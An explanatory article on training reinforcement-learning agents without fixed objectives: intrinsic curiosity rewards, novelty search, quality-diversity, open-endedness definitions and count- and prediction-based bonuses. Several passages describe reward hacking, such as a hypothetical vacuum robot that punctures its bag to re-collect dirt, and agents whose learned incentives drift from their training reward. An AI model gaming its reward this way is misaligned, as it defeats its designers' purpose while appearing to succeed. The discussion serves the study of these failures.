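# Training general agents with intrinsic rewards and open-ended environments, and the risk that the proxies are over-optimised

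## What does it mean to train an agent without a fixed objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Usually a designer picks one task and writes a score for it, such as points in a video game or the distance a robot walks. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have tried to train programs without a single fixed task. They reward a program for curiosity or novelty, or keep giving it new environments and problems, hoping that it will develop broad ability. Training still needs a number to increase, such as a measure of surprise, novelty or speed of learning. These numbers tend to become poor measures of what they stand for when training pushes hard to increase them.

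The aim is usually a *general* agent, and generality is relative. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, call one model more general than another if it meets a minimum standard on more of the tasks in some set and does at least as well as the other model on every task where the other meets that standard. This definition has no end point, so a system can keep becoming more general as long as there are tasks it cannot do.

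### Agent, environment and reward

The *agent* is the learner, and the *environment* is everything it interacts with. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, divides their interaction into time steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the *state*, and chooses an *action*. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and enters a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each action in each state.

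A robot vacuum cleaner makes a convenient example. Its state might consist of sensor readings and battery charge. Its actions might be driving, turning and running the suction, and it might earn one point for every gram of dirt that enters the bag. Grabbing the nearest crumb at any cost would be a poor policy, because training aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over time. Rewards further off usually count for less:

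return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a gram of dirt the robot collects ten steps from now counts for about 35% of a gram it collects now. Over many trials, the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

An agent has a fixed objective when its designer writes one reward function before training and keeps it unchanged throughout. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is the idea that maximising total reward can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Writing the reward function is the hard part. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding only the outcome the designer wants, not steps towards it, because a chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them even if it loses the game.

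### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Suppose a robot vacuum is rewarded for the amount of dirt that enters its bag, but its owner wants a clean floor. The dirt count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that a training process optimises in place of what the designer wants. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a hypothetical robot that punctures its bag so that the dirt falls out, then collects the same dirt over and over. The robot earns an enormous return and the floor never gets clean, even though the software is working correctly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring high on the stated reward in a way that defeats its purpose.

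The general warning is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The weight of dirt in the bag is a decent measure of cleaning because the bag normally fills only as the floor gets cleaner. But optimisation favours any way of increasing that weight, including ways that leave the floor no cleaner.

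Careful designers face the problem as much as careless ones. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats reward models in general as proxies for what the designer wants, and points out that a designer often starts with only a verbal description of the goal. Giving up the fixed objective could avoid the problem, since an agent cannot game a target that nobody has set, but whether it does depends on what replaces the target.

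### Changing the reward

One replacement for a fixed objective is to reward the agent for something other than the task. An *extrinsic reward* is for doing the task the designer wants done, while an *intrinsic reward* comes from the agent's own experience, such as surprise or novelty, whatever the task. The distinction comes from psychology. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2023) illustrates it with two students doing their mathematics homework, one out of interest and the other for the grade.

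For machines the difference is more exact, because only an intrinsic reward depends on the agent's past. An extrinsic reward is the same for the hundredth gram from under the sofa as for the first, whereas a novelty reward is high on the first visit there and low on the hundredth. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the calculation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime. That is part of the appeal, because the same formula can in principle be used in a house, a maze or a video game.

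Most systems mix the two kinds:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Designers usually set the weight β to a constant and tune it by hand, according to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The choice matters a good deal. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) reports tests of β between 0 and 5 in a small four-room world. At 5, the agent practically ignored extrinsic reward until the intrinsic bonus had decayed.

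Yu and colleagues write the mixture as λ × intrinsic + (1 − λ) × extrinsic, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent has an ordinary fixed objective, at λ = 1 the reward no longer includes the task, and values in between drop the objective partially. A β of 5, for example, corresponds to a λ of about 0.83.

The intrinsic reward is a proxy too. Designers usually reward surprise because they want the agent to explore and learn something useful. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives a small example in which a bonus for rarely seen observations steers the agent away from learning. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but leaves the machine's display off. Playing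 keeps the display on, and the display responds to button presses with digits and colours under a random rule that the agent already knows, so the agent learns nothing from it. Over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the maximum bonus chooses playing over inspecting.

This result concerns one toy machine and the best possible policies, which a real learning program might never find. Viteri and colleagues also prove that some other intrinsic rewards lead to the correct choice under certain conditions. Still, the agent in their example ends up not knowing the only thing worth knowing, even though it has no task to cheat on.

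### Changing the world

A designer can also change the agent's environment instead of its reward. Jiang and colleagues distinguish exploration within one environment, which helps an agent find the best solution there, from exploration across environments, which keeps it learning and widens what it can do. A curious vacuum in a single flat eventually runs out of things to discover, but it would also learn little in a flat far beyond its abilities. Jiang and colleagues therefore propose an inner loop of ordinary learning and an outer loop that keeps searching for training situations at the edge of what the agent can manage. They count even a very varied simulator as static if its makers fixed the range of variation beforehand. One of their examples is NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels every time someone plays.

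The vacuum may still earn one point per gram it collects in each new flat, but there is no longer a fixed list of flats, so the designer cannot write a final test in advance. Some process has to choose the next flat, and it needs a measure of which flats are too easy, too hard or dull. That measure is also a proxy. An endless supply of environments therefore moves part of the problem from the agent's reward to the process that picks its environments. A designer can also combine the two approaches by training a curious agent in an unending series of environments.

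### What counts as open-ended

Researchers call the hoped-for result *open-ended*, a term with many loose definitions and few exact ones. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact definition, under which a system is open-ended for a particular observer if and only if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

The system turns out a sequence of *artifacts*, which may be aircraft designs, scientific papers or the successive policies of an agent in training. The observer watches them arrive and keeps a statistical model that predicts the ones still to come. Let L(t, T) be the expected error in predicting artifact number T for an observer who has seen only the first t. Then:

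- The system is *novel* if, for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- The system is *learnable* if, for every T and every t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

In words, an observer who stops learning will always meet later artifacts that are harder to predict, but one who keeps learning predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the ones before it. Hughes and colleagues compare this to a research student reading another laboratory's papers. Later papers keep surprising the student, but the earlier ones help the student understand them.

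Two imaginary televisions show why the definition needs both novelty and learnability. The first shows pure noise, with each pixel equally likely to take any of 256 shades. An observer soon learns those odds, and from then on the expected log loss is 8 bits per pixel for every later frame. Since later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, the noise is not novel, even though nobody has seen these exact frames before. The second television switches from time to time to a random channel unrelated to the previous ones. The observer may well keep being surprised, but earlier channels don't help predict the next, so L(t′, T) does not in general fall below L(t, T), and the system is not learnable. The noise case matters in practice because simple curiosity methods reward raw prediction error, which noise produces indefinitely.

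Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer and the time span. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the first point with a series of new aircraft designs. A mouse would find the designs novel but unlearnable, an engineering student would find them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand them all and find none of them new. The time span matters for AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. It began to run out of novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues class it as open-ended only for that long.

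Being open-ended in this sense is different from lacking a fixed objective. AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself, is one of Hughes and colleagues' main examples of an open-ended system, yet it had a fixed objective, to win at Go. An agent that keeps collecting curiosity reward by watching a noisy screen has no task, but it produces nothing open-ended.

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could go on producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They propose measuring useful information instead. Their *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to pick an action with that expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing in proportion to time. A row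 of ten slot machines is not open-ended, however strange the machines are, because identifying one machine in ten never takes more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but their definition needs a reward against which to measure improvement, and many open-ended methods exist because nobody knows how to write that reward.

*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, provides some evidence that novelty alone can be a misleading measure. In two experimental conditions, the agents produced novel artifacts at a higher rate, but the artifacts scored lower on a combined measure of complexity (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.68 in the core condition). The extra novelty reflected noisier output. This result does not undermine Hughes and colleagues' definition, which also requires learnability in order to screen out noise.

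### Three levels of incentive

None of these definitions determines what an agent will try to do once it is capable. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "goal" here. The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes the whole training process will bring about, including safety. The *explicit incentives* are the reward or selection pressure the algorithm applies. The *agent incentives* are what the trained agent comes to pursue.

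For the vacuum, the ideal objective is a clean home with the vases intact, and the explicit incentive is a point per gram of dirt. A robot that punctures its bag exploits the gap between the two, but it is still pursuing its reward. A different failure occurs when the agent incentives differ from the explicit incentives. If the dirt in every training flat happened to lie on dark carpet, the robot might learn to seek out dark carpet. In a home with clean carpets and dirty white tiles, it would then keep vacuuming the carpets and earn almost nothing.

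Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this second gap with biological evolution. Evolution's explicit incentive is survival and reproduction, but people do not pursue reproduction as such. They have drives such as hunger, because hunger made their ancestors eat. In rich countries, where food is plentiful, obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does.

Both gaps exist in ordinary training, but the gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives starts out wider in open-ended training. A designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, which is almost exactly the goal. Rewarding a robot for surprise in the hope that it will become an all-round household robot is a bet that seeking surprise will eventually lead to useful skills. The robot could also learn to puncture its bag under this reward, because falling dust is hard to predict. Ecoffet and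 colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy, who sets the rules but only indirectly influences what people make.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that safety work can no longer rely only on checking an agent against a predefined reward, because the values that matter emerge during training and can change as it continues. An inspector can at least compare the ordinary vacuum's behaviour with the reward its designer wrote, but the written reward for a vacuum that trains on surprise in an endless series of flats contains nothing about clean floors.

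## Why would anyone give up a fixed objective?

A designer who drops the written reward loses the clearest standard for checking an agent. The main reason to drop it anyway is that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a search from reaching it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem *deceptive* if a reasonable search method that follows a measure of progress will not reach the goal in a reasonable time.

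One of their examples is the finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls. Scoring attempts by how far apart the fingers get would reward pulling, which keeps them stuck. To get free, the wearer first has to push the fingers together, which scores worse than doing nothing.

Designers can get around deception by breaking a hard goal into a graded series of easier ones, or by keeping a varied pool of candidates so that they don't all end up in the same dead end. But a graded series requires the designer to already know the intermediate steps, and nobody knows them for an ambitious goal. Variety helps less when raising the score leads away from the goal almost everywhere.

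### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, *novelty search*, is a kind of evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidate programs, scores each one, copies the high scorers with small random changes, and repeats. Normally the score measures closeness to the goal. Novelty search instead measures how much a candidate's behaviour differs from what the search has already produced:

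novelty(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here x is the new behaviour, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to it, drawn from the current population and an archive of earlier ones. The designer chooses the distance measure, dist. The score is the mean distance from x to those k behaviours. Any candidate that scores above a threshold enters the archive permanently, so later candidates score low if they repeat it.

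In the main experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. Lehman and Stanley defined its behaviour as its position when time ran out, and used the squared straight-line distance between two such positions as dist. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest predecessors scores (1 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 3, and one that stops 10 units from each of its three nearest scores 100, regardless of where the goal is.

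The competing search used the same algorithm and settings, but rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. A third version selected robots at random. In the harder maze, dead ends ran towards the goal, so a robot had to move well away from the goal to reach it. The table shows how many runs of each search found a robot that reached the goal.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
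|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Even in the medium maze, the goal-driven search needed about three times as many trials as novelty search, 56,334 on average against 18,274. In the hard maze, it did no better than random selection. A stricter objective that rewarded only robots that reached the goal would not have helped, because every robot would have scored zero until one got there, and selection until then would have been random.

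The bottom row matters as much as the famous one above it. With two outer walls removed, novelty search did not do significantly better than the goal-driven search, because a robot could wander off into empty space, where every slightly different heading ends somewhere new. Much of novelty search's advantage had come from the walls, since a robot in a closed maze soon has to learn to get round corners to finish anywhere new.

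Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different places could look identical. Recording each robot's position 200 times per trial made no significant difference. A designer who gives up the objective still has to decide which differences in behaviour count, so novelty may itself be a proxy for finding useful stepping stones.

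A score based on places might simply suit mazes, so Lehman and Stanley also tried a simulated two-legged robot with 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Rewarding distance favours a robot that falls as far forward as possible, and more than 40% of the goal-driven runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps. Novelty search rewarded new ways of falling over until the simple ones ran out. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for the goal-driven search. The single best walker from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 for the goal-driven search.

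Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is "better". The method has no pressure to refine a solution once it finds one, and they expect trouble in tasks such as pattern classification, where no walls or laws of physics limit the possible behaviours.

### Quality-diversity search

One compromise is to combine novelty with performance. Lehman and Stanley report that the roboticist Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze experiment and found that novelty alone produced solutions fastest, but novelty combined with closeness to the goal produced more exact ones. *Quality-diversity* search aims for a large collection of different solutions, each good of its kind.

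The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid, as well as choosing a measure of performance. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a solution at random from those in the grid.
2. Copy it with a small random change.
3. Test the copy to find its performance and the cell it belongs in.
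4. Keep the copy if that cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant.

In the maze, the cells could be squares of floor, and each could hold the robot that reached it fastest. A robot that heads away from the goal competes on speed only with others that finish in the same square, so it can survive and serve as a stepping stone.

Cully, Clune and colleagues used the method in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (2015) to give a six-legged robot a repertoire of about 13,000 ways to walk. They described each gait by how much of the time each leg touched the ground. When they damaged a leg, the robot usually took less than two minutes to find a gait that still worked, because it had this repertoire to search instead of only the single fastest gait.

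The grid is practical only for a small number of features. Six features with five possible values each already make 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, and every extra feature multiplies that by five. The designer also fixes the features in advance, so the search cannot discover kinds of difference the designer didn't think to include.

### The case against ambitious objectives

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman generalised their maze result in a 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argue that a score for progress helps only if the steps towards a goal look more and more like the goal, and that for ambitious goals they usually don't. Early vacuum tubes were a step towards electronic computers, but a patron who funded only work resembling a computer would have turned down the people developing the tubes.

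Their favourite evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which variations to keep. One picture of a car descended from something like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels, and nobody looking for a car would have kept that face. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation Stanley supervised, made the same point with an image experiment: a search for a chosen target can fail even though a solution exists, because the steps towards it often don't resemble it.

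These stories are subject to a selection effect. People remember the vacuum tube and the alien face because of what they led to, and forget the many novelties that led nowhere, much as most robots in the maze without outer walls ended up in empty space. Stanley and Lehman also accept that objectives work for modest goals whose last steps are already in view. That is sensible, but it makes their argument hard to test, because often nobody can tell how many steps away a goal was until somebody has reached it. The Apollo programme looks like a counterexample, but someone could reply that large rockets already existed in 1961, so the Moon was close.

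The maze results do show, more narrowly, that a plausible measure of progress can be useless as a guide, and that a search that ignores it can succeed where behaviour has natural limits.

### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Clune applied similar reasoning to AI research in a 2019 paper on *AI-generating algorithms*. He says most researchers hope to discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and eventually fit them together. Nobody knows how many blocks there are, and assembling them could be harder than finding them. Clune argues that learned solutions have tended to overtake hand-designed ones once there was enough computing power and data, as happened in computer vision. He therefore proposes letting algorithms search for the neural network's design, the way it learns, and the environments it learns in.

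Clune also has an existence proof in biological evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone specifying intelligence as the target. But evolution took billions of years on a whole planet, and it produced human-level intelligence only once that we know of, so it doesn't show that researchers could run such a process with the resources they have. Clune hopes they can keep what matters and skip most of the detail.

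Hughes and colleagues go further and argue that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended. They define such an intelligence as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies build up knowledge by continually inventing things, so a system that surpasses them in all areas has to be able to do that too.

Hughes and colleagues then argue that a fixed dataset is a poor way to produce such a system. An observer who can model the dataset will eventually stop finding anything new in the output of a model trained on it, for the same reason that television noise stops being novel. Collecting more text only partly helps, because people seldom keep a full record of how ideas and inventions develop. They expect the fastest route to resemble the scientific method, with a model that proposes ideas, tests them against evidence and learns from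 the results.

The first of these claims is close to true by definition, but it describes the finished system and leaves open how to train it. The claim about training is more interesting but weaker. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody is likely to be able to assemble an adequate fixed dataset efficiently in advance, which falls short of saying that such a dataset is impossible. They also grant that companies retrain their models on new data, and that a model's output depends on its prompt. Either can break the assumption of a fixed dataset.

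### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from reinforcement learning. Silver led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the textbook with Barto. They argue that an agent can become competent by imitating people but is unlikely to surpass them that way in many important fields. The human data that can still improve a strong model is also running out. An agent that learns by acting creates its own data, which can become more demanding as the agent improves.

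The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a form a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by trial and error.

Silver and Sutton also object that developers often reward language models by having people judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. An expert can guess from a recipe whether a cake will be good, but someone has to eat the cake to find out. An agent that learns from the expert's guess can't get credit for a recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton call the alternative a *grounded* reward, which measures the consequences of an action, such as an exam result or the strength of a new material.

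The same reasoning applies to how an agent thinks. An agent trained only on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by running experiments, so an agent that never tests what it learns from people will repeat their mistakes.

The essay breaks only partly with fixed objectives. Silver and Sutton suggest that, for a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The user's satisfaction would then adjust the combination over time, though the safety of this kind of correction is disputed. The reward changes, but it is still extrinsic. A robot rewarded for finding surprises would depart much further from a fixed objective, because its reward would be intrinsic.

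### The case for keeping one reward

Silver and Sutton had earlier defended a fixed reward. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), written with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, they proposed that an agent could acquire all the abilities people associate with intelligence by maximising a single reward in a rich environment. One example is a squirrel whose only reward is for avoiding hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise nuts, climb to them, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. It would need almost none of these abilities to earn the same reward in a bare cage with a food dispenser.

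The designer can keep one simple reward and put the variety into the environment, which is a serious argument against the view that general ability requires many goals or none. The argument also fits the success of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which mastered chess, shogi and Go with a reward for winning. AlphaZero played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did.

However, the hypothesis does not remove the problem of deception. It concerns the abilities an agent would need to earn a lot of reward, while novelty search addresses whether learning will ever produce those abilities. *Reward Is Enough* offers no guarantee about how much experience that would take. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, the goal-driven search would have given its highest score to a robot that reached the goal, but it failed to find one in 37 of 40 runs. So both sides can be right, because one reward may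 be enough to define a capable agent even if searching for higher reward does not find one.

In the 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton still cite the argument, but they acknowledge a practical problem with it. An agent that optimises only one signal does not look like a general-purpose system that people can direct to whatever they want. They propose an adjustable reward to fix this.

### The companies betting on experience

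Both men now have companies. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*. It was Europe's largest ever seed round (a company's first major round of investment). Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company had no product when it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing in June.

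Ineffable Intelligence plans to build what Silver calls a "superlearner". In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describe a system that learns everything from the consequences of its own actions, without imitation or initial training on human data. That goes further than AlphaProof, which started with human proofs. The system would also have to rediscover language, which existing models learn from text.

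Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed in 2026, after both left the AI company Keen Technologies. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes their "big world hypothesis", that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion adjustable parameters that keeps learning as it runs and uses 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* reports more modest early results, from tests in which a new learning rule picked out a real pattern in a noisy stream of data while the standard method learned the noise.

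The company's name recalls a design that Sutton set out in *The Oak Architecture*, a talk for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. An agent of this kind would keep setting itself smaller tasks. It would base each task on some feature of its experience, learn a skill for the task, learn to predict what using the skill does, and then plan with those predictions. For a vacuum-cleaning agent, the feature might be a doorway and the skill getting through it. Nobody would have to list the tasks beforehand, but Sutton still calls having a goal a central part of intelligence in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview.

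The two companies seem to disagree about where an agent's experience should come from. Huang and Lin describe a world "built to teach" Ineffable's agent. Sutton and Javed argue on the podcast that the real world is far more complex than any simulator, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake".

Sutton also argued in June 2026 that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it can imitate but cannot evaluate its own output, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. The objection is fair for models that only imitate, but frontier models no longer learn by imitation alone.

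### What current models can do without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games without instructions, is a useful check on these claims. A player has to explore to find out what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation published *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to verified ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% on the standard setup for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

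Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey from July 2026, describes how companies train frontier models. The models first learn from a huge amount of human-made data, mostly text. Reinforcement learning follows, at first with people rewarding the answers they liked. Increasingly, models practise on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. Transformer credits this practice with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what the models know still comes from the human-made data. The survey does not cover the training of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 specifically.

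If these two models followed the general recipe, their scores count against the expectation that models that start from human text would stay helpless in unfamiliar worlds. Hughes and colleagues predicted in 2024 that scaling up training on passive data alone would soon stop bringing much improvement. We can't tell from the ARC-AGI-3 results whether they were right, because the general recipe already mixes passive data with trial and error. Nor can we tell whether open-ended training was necessary, or whether either company used it.

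The claim about superhuman AI is even harder to test with a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 has a finite number of games, and people can solve all of them. Testing for open-endedness would require following a system's discoveries long enough to see whether the novelty runs out, as it began to with AdA.

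## How do curiosity and novelty rewards work?

Belikov credits the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods for artificial curiosity. In 1990 and 1991, Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning program where its predictions failed and, in a second version, where its predictions were improving. Researchers have since added rewards for reaching rarely visited places, gaining information and having control. Each reward measures something that often accompanies useful exploration.

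### Counting visits

The simplest novelty reward depends on a visit count:

bonus = β / √N

N is the number of times the agent has been in a state, and β scales the bonus. The formula uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average over N observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent has the least evidence about what its actions do.

Take a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with β = 1. The agent has visited A 100 times, B four times and C once, so the squares are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Suppose it stands in A and plans two steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.9. Staying in A earns 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Walking to B and on to C earns 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent walks. (These sums ignore the small drop in each bonus along the way.)

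The novelty reward for C also falls, reaching 0.1 after 100 visits. Once all three squares in the corridor are down to 0.1, a new square through a door from C is worth ten times as much as any of them. The falling reward also means that the task eventually matters more than novelty, since a coin worth 0.3 is worth less than a new square but more than one visited 100 times.

Counting works only if the agent can tell when it is back in the same state. On a video-game screen, one moving enemy can make an image new, so most counts stay at zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a *pseudo-count*. They trained a density model, which assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. If ρ is an image's probability before the model learns from it, and ρ′ is its probability just afterwards,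 then:

pseudo-count = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

The formula treats the model's probabilities as if they came from counts, with ρ = N/n before the visit and ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1) after it, and solves for the pseudo-count N. If one more visit raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.4, the pseudo-count is 0.25 × 0.6 / 0.15 = 1. If the probability rises only to 0.2574, the pseudo-count is about 25, because the model had little left to learn.

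Bellemare and colleagues checked this in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side started near zero and grew roughly in line with real visits. It was only a fraction of the true count, but it was higher for common events than for rare ones, which is the main requirement for a bonus.

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates how often an agent has visited a state by training a network to predict random labels. Each visit is labelled +1 or −1 at random, and the network's best prediction for a state is the average of its labels so far. The average of N such labels has an expected square of 1/N, so the count can be estimated from the square of the network's output. The paper calls counting principled but says it is not the dominant approach in practice.

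### Rewarding prediction errors

Another family of methods rewards surprise directly. The agent learns a *forward model*, which predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the reward is the size of the prediction error.

Predicting every pixel is a poor way to produce a curiosity reward. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No practical model will predict where each leaf goes, so the agent would stay curious about the leaves indefinitely, even though they make no difference to it.

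Their agent instead predicts a summary of the next image, a list of 288 numbers called φ. To learn which details belong in the summary, a second network called the *inverse model* looks at the summaries of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took in between. Leaves don't help with that guess, so training gives the network no reason to encode them. The reward is:

reward = (η/2) × ‖φ̂(next image) − φ(next image)‖²

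Here φ̂ is the forward model's prediction, the double bars measure the distance between the two lists, and η is a scaling constant.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze from the shooting game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. When the vest was 270 steps away, a standard agent never learned to reach it and the curious agent always did. At 350 steps, the curious agent succeeded in 66% of runs, while a version that predicted pixels never did.

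The summary can also leave out too much. An approaching car matters to an agent, but the inverse model may not need the car to guess the agent's last action. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists this as a possible weakness of the method.

### Random network distillation

Two months later came a method that does without a forward model. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, start with a *target* network whose random settings never change. It turns each image x into a list of numbers, f(x), which mean nothing but are always the same for the same image. A *predictor* network, f̂, learns to reproduce those numbers on the images the agent encounters, and its error is the reward:

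reward = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The error is small on familiar images and large on new kinds, so it works as a rough novelty detector. The method never predicts what happens next, so random events do not make its target unpredictable. It needs careful scaling of images and rewards because the frozen network cannot adjust to its inputs.

The reward would vanish everywhere if the predictor learned to copy the target on every possible image, including ones the agent has never seen. Burda and colleagues tested for this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of another digit, and its error on the other digit fell only as it saw more of them. They concluded that ordinary training does not make the predictor generalise too far. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two serious drawbacks of the method: the reward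 gradually disappears, and the method is sensitive to how the random network is set up.

### Rewarding what the agent learns

An agent can make a large error without learning anything from it. *Information gain* rewards the change in the agent's beliefs:

information gain = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the agent assigns equal probability to a door being locked or unlocked, trying the handle gives it one bit of information, and trying again gives it none. However, the agent needs a probability for every world model it is considering, and updating them all is often impractical.

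Bellemare and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of density models, information gain is never more than 1 divided by the pseudo-count. At a pseudo-count of 100, information gain is therefore at most 0.01, while the square-root bonus is 0.1. Kolter and Ng had earlier shown that a bonus capped in proportion to 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal exploration, because it fades too fast. Bellemare and colleagues therefore argue for the square-root bonus, although its guarantee covers only small worlds where exact counting is possible.

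*Learning progress*, the idea behind Schmidhuber's second version, is easier to state:

learning progress = error before an observation − error after it

A learning-progress reward equals the drop in the agent's prediction error, so if the error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the reward is 0.3. The agent gets no reward for watching a blank wall, because its error is already zero, and none on average for watching pure noise, because its error never falls. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues brought the idea into developmental robotics, the study of robots that learn somewhat as children do, in 2007.

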